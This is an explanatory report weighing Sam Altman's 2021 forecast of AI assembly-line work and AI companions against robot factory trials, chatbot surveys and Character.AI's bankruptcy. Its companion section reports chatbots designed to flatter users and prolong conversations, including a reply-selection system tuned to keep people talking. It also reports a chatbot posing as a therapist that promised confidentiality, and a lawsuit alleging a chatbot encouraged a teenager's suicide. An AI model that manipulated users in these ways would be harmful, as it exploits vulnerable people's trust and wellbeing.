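# Sam Altman's 2021 forecast of AI assembly-line work and AI companions: where it stands at the end of 2026

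## What Altman forecast in 2021, and what would count as coming true

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. He is also a former president of Y Combinator, a fund that backs start-ups. On March 16, 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT came out, he published an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the long-running pattern of computer chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) imagined housing, education, food and clothing getting cheaper at that pace. He argued that labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain, and that AI would supply it for very little money.

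The sentence about assembly lines and companions comes near the top, and Altman does not return to either subject. Most of the essay is about tax. He argued that if software does more and more of the work, power moves from workers to owners, and most people end up worse off unless policy changes. He proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, landowners would pay, in dollars, 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a portion of the proceeds.

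He also estimated what the fund might pay. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion. He assumed both would double in ten years, then subtracted 15% because the tax itself would depress prices, which left $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. The calculation hardly depends on AI, because Altman based the doubling of company values on the average growth of the past century and assumed land would grow only somewhat faster than it had historically. So nobody can infer from the dollar figures how much factory work he expected machines to be doing by then.

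### The wording

Altman's forecast has three steps. Within five years, "computer programs that can think" would read legal papers and advise patients. In "the next decade", he wrote, "they will do assembly-line work and maybe even become companions". In the decades after that, they would do "almost everything", including making new scientific discoveries. A commenter copied the passage, with the same wording, into an Indie Hackers forum thread, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), the day after publication.

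"The next decade" probably means the ten years from 2021, because when Altman projects asset values "over the next decade" he starts from their 2021 values and describes the result as the position "a decade from now". It could also mean the ten years after the first five, which would move the deadline to 2036. Counting from March 2021, the legal and medical claims were due by March 2026, and the assembly-line and companion claims are due by March 2031 (the 2031 horizon). The last step has no end date.

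"They" refers to programs that can think, which excludes most of the machinery already in factories in 2021. A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that engineers have programmed, such as welding a car door, with little or no learning, and Altman would not have called that thinking. He had in mind something closer to a learned controller, which is software that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Engineers train it on examples or by trial instead of programming it step by step. The shape of the machine does not matter. A humanoid robot, with a roughly human upper body and arms on legs or wheels, would qualify if a learned controller ran it, and so would a single arm bolted to a bench.

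"Assembly-line work" is narrower than factory work, which also includes jobs such as carrying boxes to the line. On an assembly line, each worker or machine repeatedly assembles one part of a product within a fixed cycle time, the number of seconds allowed for each repetition.

"Companions" is a looser term, because Altman did not specify a product or a kind of relationship. It clearly covers chatbots that companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell for an ongoing personal relationship with a character. It should also cover a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude when someone uses it for company, because whether a program is a companion depends on how a person treats it.

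Altman gave no quantities, so it is unclear whether AI doing assembly-line work in one factory would fulfill the forecast or whether most factories would have to change over. He wrote that AI "will" do assembly-line work and used "maybe" only for companions.

### Three readings

With no quantity in the text, the verdict depends on how much a reader demands. There are three reasonable levels.

| Reading | Assembly-line work | Companions |
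|---|---|---|
| Weak: the thing exists in real use | A learned controller does at least one assembly task on a line that makes goods for sale | Some people keep up a continuing relationship with a program |
| Middle: it is routine and pays its way | Manufacturers run such systems shift after shift, within the line's cycle time, and save money by it | Large numbers of people turn to a program for company as an ordinary habit, and the firms that provide it cover their costs |
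| Strong: it covers most of the activity named | Such systems do most of the assembly-line work there is | Most people with access to such programs have one as a companion |

If the weak reading was already true in March 2021, a forecast that it would be true by 2031 carries no information. This is a problem for companions, because Replika was on sale years before the essay. Altman also wrote that programs would "maybe even" become companions, so he must have meant more than the existence of a chatbot with some devoted users. Likewise, a learned controller that was already working on an assembly line in early 2021 cannot count as the factory forecast coming true.

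The strong reading, in which programs do most assembly work and most people have an AI companion, goes beyond what Altman wrote. He put "almost everything" in the third step, in later decades, and the strong reading would have the world a good part of the way there by the end of the second. Ordinary usage also supports a weaker reading. "Nurses give injections" means that nurses routinely give them, and it stays true if doctors give plenty of injections too.

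The middle reading is therefore the fairest test, and it fits the essay's argument that AI will shift power from labour to capital. A handful of trial robots would not cause that shift, but it would begin if manufacturers bought machines because they cost less than wages. The economic argument arguably needs the strong reading, because Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall "toward zero", but he put no date on that fall.

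The economist William Gale was similarly lenient about the essay's headline claim, the halving of all prices every two years. He did not take it literally in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar hosted by the AI governance research group GovAI. He thought that if productivity in half the economy doubled every four years, Altman would claim a victory and the change would be massive.

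Leaving these choices unstated easily leads to scoring errors. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymously compiled online archive of AI predictions, combined the five-year and ten-year forecasts, dated both to 2025, and marked them incorrect. That date is too early even for the legal and medical claims, and about six years too early for the others. The archive also required AI to do legal and medical work reliably, at a professional standard and without human oversight, though Altman wrote nothing about oversight. Its entry says that deployment "remains assistive", which means that programs are in use for this work, and the weak reading requires only that.

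### What "maybe" is worth

A hedge changes how much credit a forecaster earns, and the Brier score makes the effect visible. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If AI companions do arrive, a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 50% gives Altman (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and one who takes it to mean 70% gives him (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. "Maybe even" arguably suggests a probability below 50%. At 30%, the score is 0.49, which is poor for a forecast that most people would remember as correct. If companions do not arrive, the 30% reading scores 0.09 and the 70% reading scores 0.49. The 50% reading scores 0.25 either way, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question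 shows no foresight.

The assembly-line claim has no such hedge. Reading "will" as 95% gives it a Brier score of 0.0025 if it comes true and about 0.90 if it does not.

The choice of reading can affect the score as much as the probability assigned to "maybe" does. If "maybe" means 70%, and by 2031 companions have met the middle reading but not the strong one, the companion forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 on the middle reading and 0.49 on the strong one. Altman gave no probabilities, so all of these are a reader's guesses. A Brier score on one or two forecasts is also weak evidence of skill, because the measure becomes informative only when averaged over many.

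### What Altman has said since

Altman stood by the forecast at first. At the GovAI seminar in early 2022, he told the audience to take the essay's technological predictions seriously because they might be better than average, but he called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

In April 2022, when OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions, Altman began saying that automation was arriving in an unexpected order. He recalled in *DALL•E 2* that the conventional wisdom ten years earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and creative work last if at all. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. Ivanov (2023), in *SAM ALTMAN*, quoted him making the same point about what "everybody thought".

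Altman was correcting a view older than the 2021 essay, not retracting the essay itself. The essay had already put legal and medical work five years ahead of the assembly line, and its three steps do not include creative work. At a conference in October 2023 he said that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought". *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares this with his remarks at the same conference in 2014, when he said that computers were nowhere near being any good at cases requiring "judgment or creativity or empathy". The mention of empathy is relevant to the companion forecast, because seven years later he thought that programs might become companions. None of his remarks about order gives a date, so they don't change the 2031 horizon, but they do suggest that by 2022 he expected physical work to come late in the sequence.

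In 2025, Altman first gave a year for useful robots. In an on-stage interview, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), he said that 2027 would be when robots go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value", but immediately added that this was a guess off the top of his head. He was more cautious in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" able to do tasks in the real world. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), dates the post to June 10. Robots that create serious economic value would be close to the middle reading, and the arrival of robots would be nearer the weak one. He mentioned factories only when he wrote that progress will speed up a great deal if people build the first million humanoid robots in the old way and those robots can then run the whole supply chain, including factories. He did not say when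 that would happen.

Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, reported in May that OpenAI was recruiting for robotics, an early ambition that it had largely shelved. In the same month, The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* described Altman's hope for factories of robots that people could direct to make whatever they needed. That goes well beyond his 2021 forecast, which was only that programs would do the work of existing assembly lines.

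Later in the year, on the podcast Invest Like the Best, he predicted that robotics would have its equivalent of ChatGPT's release in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a summary of the conversation. The test was whether ordinary people could give a robot a hard task and see it done. The new date was a year or two later than the 2027 guess, but the earlier test was economic value and the new one was public astonishment. A robot could pass either test without working on an assembly line. In September, Altman made a firmer commitment but gave no date. "We will definitely do a humanoid," he said, according to Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. OpenAI had disclosed no prototype or production schedule.

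Altman has said much less about companions. In a 2022 interview with Hoffman, in *AI for the Next Era*, he expected start-ups to adapt large models into specialised ones, and listed "a friend" alongside medicine and using a computer. He no longer said "maybe", but he gave no date or scale. *The Gentle Singularity* has no forecast about companions, an omission that one participant in the forum thread complained about. Altman did write there that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and that "we don't care very much about machines", which fits poorly with the strong reading.

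Altman's recent remarks on the wider economy are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that in March he predicted "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. Another Fortune article repeated his September 2025 remark that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of today's economic tasks before very long. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In 2021 he had called the changes "unstoppable". But the 2026 statement is a preference about where automation should end, and he can hold it while still expecting programs to become capable of almost everything.

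Altman has also admitted that he misjudged the pace of change. City AM's *'Delighted to be wrong'* reported in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. In August he went further on another podcast, saying that the economy has so much inertia that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He was talking about how slowly businesses and their customers change their habits, which would hold back the middle reading of the assembly-line claim much more than the weak one. But The Next Web pointed out that he did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks wrong, or by how much. He has set no later date for the assembly line or for companions, and both claims still fall due in March 2031.

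## AI on the assembly line

### The robots already in factories

Factories already had millions of robots when Altman published his essay in 2021. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 5 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*), more than double the number seven years earlier. That growth of about 10% a year implies roughly 3 million robots in 2021. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

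Most of this growth is not evidence for the forecast, because the great majority of these machines are conventional industrial robots, which use no thinking program and were already growing in number before 2021. They work because the factory around them is orderly. A welding arm, for example, can repeat a programmed path all day because a conveyor stops every car body in the same place. IFR's total includes some arms with learned controllers, but its headline figures do not list them separately.

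### How a learned controller works

Engineers call the usual design a vision-language-action model. Cameras on the robot take pictures, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. A neural network turns the pictures, together with an instruction such as "put the bracket in the empty slot", into long lists of numbers. From these it computes a short sequence of target positions for the joints, typically covering about a second. The motors carry out some or all of the sequence, and the process repeats with new pictures.

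Figure, a Californian start-up that makes humanoid robots, describes a factory job in *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. Bins and parts never arrive in quite the same position, so the robot has to keep looking and correcting its movements as it goes, rather than follow a programmed path. Figure calls the robot's controller, Helix 02, a "pixels-to-actions" model.

Training usually begins with demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control, and each recorded moment pairs what the cameras saw with what the person did. The training software then adjusts the network to make this quantity small, averaged over all the recorded moments:

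error = (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

Mercedes-Benz production workers taught the Apollo humanoid partly by remote control, according to Metalworking News' *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*. Good demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so a robot that learns only by copying them can make a small mistake and end up in a position that no demonstration covered. Its next prediction is then worse, and the mistakes build on each other.

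Practice helps with this. The robot attempts the task many times, in simulation or in reality, and the training software reinforces the movements that led to success. In a well-known early example, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. It had disbanded its robotics team by mid-2021, and is now hiring for robotics again. Tesla uses both methods for its Optimus humanoid, training it first on human data and then through large amounts of practice in simulation and the real world, according to a report on the company's October earnings call by 胡 (2026), *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*.

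Learned controllers still fail under some factory conditions. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists reflections and dust, which confuse the cameras, and materials the robot has not handled before. Soft materials are especially difficult to handle. Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-robot company Aitu, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms if gripped with too much force and falls if gripped with too little.

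The hardware also wears out. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that Optimus's fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant use, and that Tesla had to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

### Moving parts and assembling them

The new robots mostly load machines or bring the right parts to the line (logistics) rather than fix parts to the product (assembly). At carmakers their most common job is sequencing, which means taking parts out of mixed containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the line will need them. This suits a slow robot because it can start early and build up a stock of filled trolleys, whereas at a station on the line it would hold up every station after it.

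The best-documented trial at a carmaker is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and its first part came close to assembly work. During 2025 the Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, and conventional robots welded them together. BMW's press release (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*) confirms that the robot did this for ten months and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* adds that it ran ten-hour shifts on weekdays, loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, and had to place them to within 5 millimetres. Figure credits hand-eye coordination algorithms and calibration tools, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the robot learned and how much engineers programmed.

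Figure's account also gives three demanding targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions in a shift. Figure did not publish results for them alongside the targets. At three parts per cycle, the reported total of 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles over 1,250 hours, or an average of about 150 seconds per cycle. That is slower than the target, but the robot may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so the average does not show whether it could keep up an 84-second cycle through whole shifts.

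In June 2026 BMW started its successor, Figure 03, on sequencing parts in the same plant. The job is harder for the controller because the parts arrive unsorted and the robot must also pull a heavy cart, but it is further from assembly. Human workers still fit the parts to the car. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours before it needs charging, and that BMW is still validating the application and has announced no target for robot numbers. BMW is also trying AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the technology company Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that the trial covers battery manufacturing and exterior component production.

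The other German carmakers are at an earlier stage. Mercedes-Benz has tested Apollo, made by the American company Apptronik, at plants in Berlin and in Kecskemét, Hungary. heise online's *Humanoid robots* put the number at fewer than ten in March 2025, and in August 2026 Mercedes was still testing them on sorting and handling components. Audi announced a trial of a wheeled humanoid, Agile One, in October 2026. It takes place in a laboratory at Ingolstadt and not on a production line. Audi's logistics staff and machines make about a million picks a day, but that describes the existing operation and not the robots, as Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) pointed out. (Le Fil Robotique is a French site that publishes AI-written summaries of trade news, so its details are second-hand.)

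Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has the most explicit timetable. It plans to use Atlas humanoids for sequencing at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028 and for assembling vehicle components by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* reported that more than 25,000 would eventually work across the group, with Kia's Georgia plant following in 2029. Boston Dynamics' leaders explained at the launch why assembly comes second, saying that Atlas is not dexterous enough to threaten many human jobs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai to deploy AI powered humanoid robots at Georgia auto factory* (2026).

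Tesla has started building Optimus on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. But its quarterly report gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or sales revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Musk expects to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, the year Altman once guessed economically useful robots would arrive. Before then, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots, largely to practise tasks and collect data.

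Chinese companies have put more robots to work and published more figures. In June 2026, the electronics manufacturer Longcheer ran eight humanoids from the Shanghai company Agibot around the clock for six days on a tablet production line, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The robots loaded, unloaded and moved materials. Several garment manufacturers are testing Aitu's robots, which separate pieces of cut fabric and align them for sewing. PIABOT Robotics' G2 robot has worked in electronics assembly and on a line for car safety equipment.

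Fifteen humanoid robots from Leju Robotics have been loading wheel bearings into machine tools for more than two months at Zhaofeng, a car-parts supplier in Hangzhou. Le Fil Robotique describes this as routine operation rather than a demonstration.

The robot maker UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). There, UBTech's wheeled robots unload pallets, refill bins and carry parts between stations, while fixed automatic screwdriving stations install more than 2,000 fasteners.

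| Site and robot | Task | Robots | Speed against a worker | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03 | Sequencing | Not given | Slower | BMW |
| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo | Carrying parts, first quality checks | Fewer than 10 (2025) | Not given | Mercedes-Benz |
| Audi Ingolstadt, Agile One | Sequencing, in a laboratory | Not given | Not given | Audi |
| Zhaofeng, Leju humanoids | Loading machine tools | 15 | 35–40 seconds against about 15 | Leju and Zhaofeng |
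| Longcheer, Agibot humanoids | Loading and unloading | 8 | Not given | Agibot |
| Seat-belt parts line, G2 | Tapping holes | 1 | 12.9 seconds at best against about 18 | PIABOT |
| Garment factories, Aitu robots | Separating and aligning fabric | Not given | Not given | Aitu |
| UBTech Liuzhou, Cruzr | Moving parts between stations | Not given | Not given | UBTech |

### Speed and error rates

The G2's result is the only one in the table where the robot beats the worker. The job was tapping holes (cutting screw threads) in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker takes 18 seconds per part, or 200 parts an hour. The robot takes 12.9 seconds, or 279 an hour, about 40% more. However, Xinhua reported that the robot took "as little as" 12.9 seconds, so this compares its best time with a worker's typical one, and the average gain was probably smaller. Factories have also long automated machining jobs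 such as tapping.

Zhaofeng's robots are more typical. A humanoid there takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, so it needs 19 to 21 hours to do what a skilled worker does in eight. The factory's fixed robot arms take 10 to 15 seconds on some operations. Zhaofeng's chairman said humanoids will have to get close to 15 seconds before the company uses them more widely, and expected them to reach that speed within six months to a year.

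The two companies report an output of more than 60,000 parts, or about 4,000 for each of the 15 robots. At 40 seconds per part, each robot would have spent only around 44 hours loading in more than two months. Either the robots were idle most of the time, or each part went through several stations and the robots loaded it more than once.

Reliability figures also need some arithmetic. PIABOT says that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. That does not mean its error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is about 3/n, so here

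p ≈ 3 / 2,283 ≈ 0.13%

A robot with that error rate would average about three mistakes in a shift of this length, so a flawless shift would be unlikely but possible. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose this shift because it went well. One clean shift is good evidence that the robot is fairly reliable, but weak evidence of how it would perform over a month of production.

Aitu reports a 97% success rate at separating fabric, for one type of product and one type of cloth. That is about one failure in 33 attempts, so at 120 pieces an hour, someone would have to step in three or four times an hour. Zhaofeng's 98% is one failure in 50. The companies do not say what counts as success or whether human help is allowed.

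A worker who watches several machines can handle occasional stoppages, but they are too disruptive on a long assembly line. If a product passes through 50 stations and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 60% of products get through without a stoppage (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

### The dispute over humanoids

Humanoid robots are still rare. About 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to IFR figures that Reuters obtained before publication (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). That is a little over 1% of the number of conventional robot installations, and it includes robots outside factories. Many did no productive work. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said research institutions had bought many, and companies had bought others to generate training data. Carmakers had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers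 of robots in their plants."

The makers' targets are far higher. Agibot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, and Figure intends to raise annual production from 12,000 to 100,000 within four years. The Chinese government wants the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year. Bank of America forecasts worldwide shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which would require shipments to almost double every year. These numbers measure how many robots companies make or place, not how much work the robots do. Agibot's head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, said that manufacturing capacity is not the main bottleneck; the difficulty is finding profitable uses.

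Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called humanoid robots a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" in remarks to the New York Times, quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less, and car plants have already automated much of what is easy to automate. General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, said that hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are", and the company is experimenting with robotic arms and hands without legs.

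The makers reply that fixed machines are cheap only when the work stays the same. Figure argues that conventional arms cannot do BMW's sequencing job because it combines picking up thin parts with hauling a cart. Zhaofeng says some of its export orders are for only 250 to 300 sets, so its factory changes products too often for a dedicated machine to be worth setting up. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, and says garment factories cannot recruit enough people. These arguments are reasonable for particular niches, but they do not show that a humanoid is cheaper than a worker on an ordinary high-volume line. BMW says its robots are still slower than people.

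The argument over legs hardly matters to Altman's forecast, because stationary arms with learned controllers also count. Dexterity is the more serious problem, because assembly requires it whatever the robot's shape. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from video, because human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. Robot makers have begun to address this; Figure 03, for example, has touch sensors and a camera in each palm. But Tesla and Boston Dynamics both concede that hands are unsolved. Brooks and the makers therefore largely agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about how soon more data and better sensors will fix that.

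### How each reading stands

The weak reading, a single assembly task on a working line, has probably come true, though narrowly. Figure 02 placed parts for welding on a working BMW line for most of a year, and PIABOT reports that the G2 has worked in electronics assembly. A strict reader could object that other robots did the welding at BMW, that Figure has not shown how much its robot had learned, and that PIABOT gives no details. There may well be a clearer case among stationary arms with learned controllers, which attract less publicity than humanoids.

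The middle reading, routine use that covers its cost, has not come true. Zhaofeng's robots are in routine use but work less than half as fast as a human worker. Aitu's payback period is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate from trials. The strong reading is far from true. Even if every humanoid sold in 2025 were on an assembly line, there would be one humanoid for every 700 conventional robots.

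The decisive period falls late in Altman's decade, according to the suppliers' own dates. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots on single processes, and to begin using them together across several tasks between 2028 and 2030. Hyundai's schedule is similar, with sequencing in 2028 and assembly by 2030. If these dates hold, the middle reading could come true shortly before the 2031 horizon. Even if Hyundai meets its assembly date at the start of 2030, that leaves little more than a year for any delay.

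## AI as a companion

An AI companion doesn't have to handle physical objects, and this part of Altman's forecast is much further along than the part about assembly-line work. The harder problem is deciding which uses of AI count as companionship.

### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot uses a language model, a program that continues text one fragment at a time, to write replies as a character. A written description gives the character a name, a personality, a way of speaking and perhaps a shared history with the user. The model retains nothing between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the app sends the model a single text containing the character description, some stored memories, the latest part of the conversation and the new message. The model then writes what the character would say next.

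A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and two years of daily chat will not fit. Character.AI and Replika therefore use memory systems to bring back earlier conversations and details about the user, as Chen (2026), in *AI's Secret 31% Find Friends With These 5 Tools*, describes. In a common design, the app saves short notes such as "her sister is called Ana", and a second model turns each note into a vector, a list of numbers that puts notes with similar meanings close together. The app turns the user's new message into a vector as well (q) and compares it with each stored note (m):

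similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

A score near 1 means the two are about the same thing, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The app adds the highest-scoring notes to the model's input. A user who mentions a family dinner may then get a question about Ana. If the search doesn't return the note about Ana, the character responds as if the user had never mentioned her.

Companies also design these products so that people return. Their methods include sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), humanlike design, prolonging conversations and weak ways of ending them, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published a direct test of such design in 2023. It trained a second model to predict whether a user would carry on talking after a given reply. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies,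 and the app sent the one predicted most likely to keep the user talking. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. A reply can score well because it is kind or because it makes leaving awkward.

### When the character changes

An AI companion depends on a model and a company that the user doesn't control, so the user can lose it if the product is shut down. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this risk among the potentially harmful traits, along with the lack of a natural end to the relationship.

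In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play, which many subscribers had paid for. Chatbots that had been affectionate for years began to change the subject. Users on Reddit described the change as a bereavement, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1.

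The characters' names, faces and stored memories had stayed the same, but users missed the way the characters had behaved towards them. Luka could change that behaviour for everyone in one update.

### Replika and Character.AI

Replika also provides a baseline for the 2021 forecast. It had been available since 2017, and half a million people downloaded it in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in 2024 that more than 30 million people had signed up. That figure includes every account ever opened, so the number of people who still talk to a Replika must be much lower.

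Character.AI, where users write and share characters, reached a larger regular audience, with about 20 million monthly users by 2025. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. In 2024 Google paid to license its technology and rehired the founders. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) gives the fee as $2.7 billion.

Character.AI then faced lawsuits over harm to minors. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) recounts that the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s, which cut off part of its core audience. Robb, of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, describes Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers.

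On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its debts. It reported assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each (KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and has chosen to sell the app to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The bid exceeds $32 million with non-cash items, and Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A Delaware judge will consider both deals at a hearing starting December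 7.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes its users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recalls a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". State attorneys general have objected to the transfer. The company replies that the buyer will run the platform, so users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that the sale excludes under-18 accounts.

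Character.AI's bankruptcy seems to be weak evidence against Altman's forecast, because the company's losses were small relative to its audience. If it still had 20 million monthly users, a loss of $8.5 million a month came to about 43 cents per user. Roughly 850,000 extra subscribers paying $10 a month, or about 4% of the audience, would have closed the gap. The real share would be higher, because app stores take a cut and the audience probably shrank after the company restricted minors. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It also faced lawsuits that a new entrant would not inherit.

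Millions used the product and someone is paying to keep it open, so the failure is poor evidence that people do not want AI companions. It does count against the middle reading's other condition, that providers cover their costs, because the best-known dedicated companion company could not do so even with one of the largest audiences in the field.

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, other states have followed, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, according to UT Austin. The New York and California laws require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. These rules add to operators' costs, but neither law bans companions for adults.

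### How many people use AI for company

Much of this use has moved to general-purpose assistants. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a Stanford report on a workshop co-organised with Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

The most detailed survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet engage with AI socially or emotionally. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 people in May, and 1,000 of those who qualified answered the full questionnaire (Rainie and Husser, 2026). To qualify, people had to have used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. In this group, 66% had used AI for amusement, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

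Of the 27%, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 20% used it when lonely. Those groups make up about 8% and 5% of adult internet users, and their use is closer to what most people mean by having a companion.

Other surveys of American adults with narrow questions give similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reported that 6% had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one.

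Using AI for company is much more common among young people. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of those users rated the relationship as middling. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

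| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement | 27% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, same survey | US adult internet users | Considers AI a friend | About 8% |
| Rainie and Husser, same survey | US adult internet users | Used AI when lonely | About 5% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
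| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 US adults | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection | 6% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault, November 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The United States has about 270 million adults, so 4% to 8% is roughly 11 million to 22 million people.

User totals for individual apps are a poor measure of how many people use AI as a companion. Among the companion users in Elon's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Adding up the users of dedicated apps would miss most companion use, while counting every ChatGPT user would include hundreds of millions who only want help with tasks such as writing emails. Surveys of children can also count too broadly. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported Common Sense Media's finding that nearly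 half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used "an AI chatbot or companion", a category that includes homework help.

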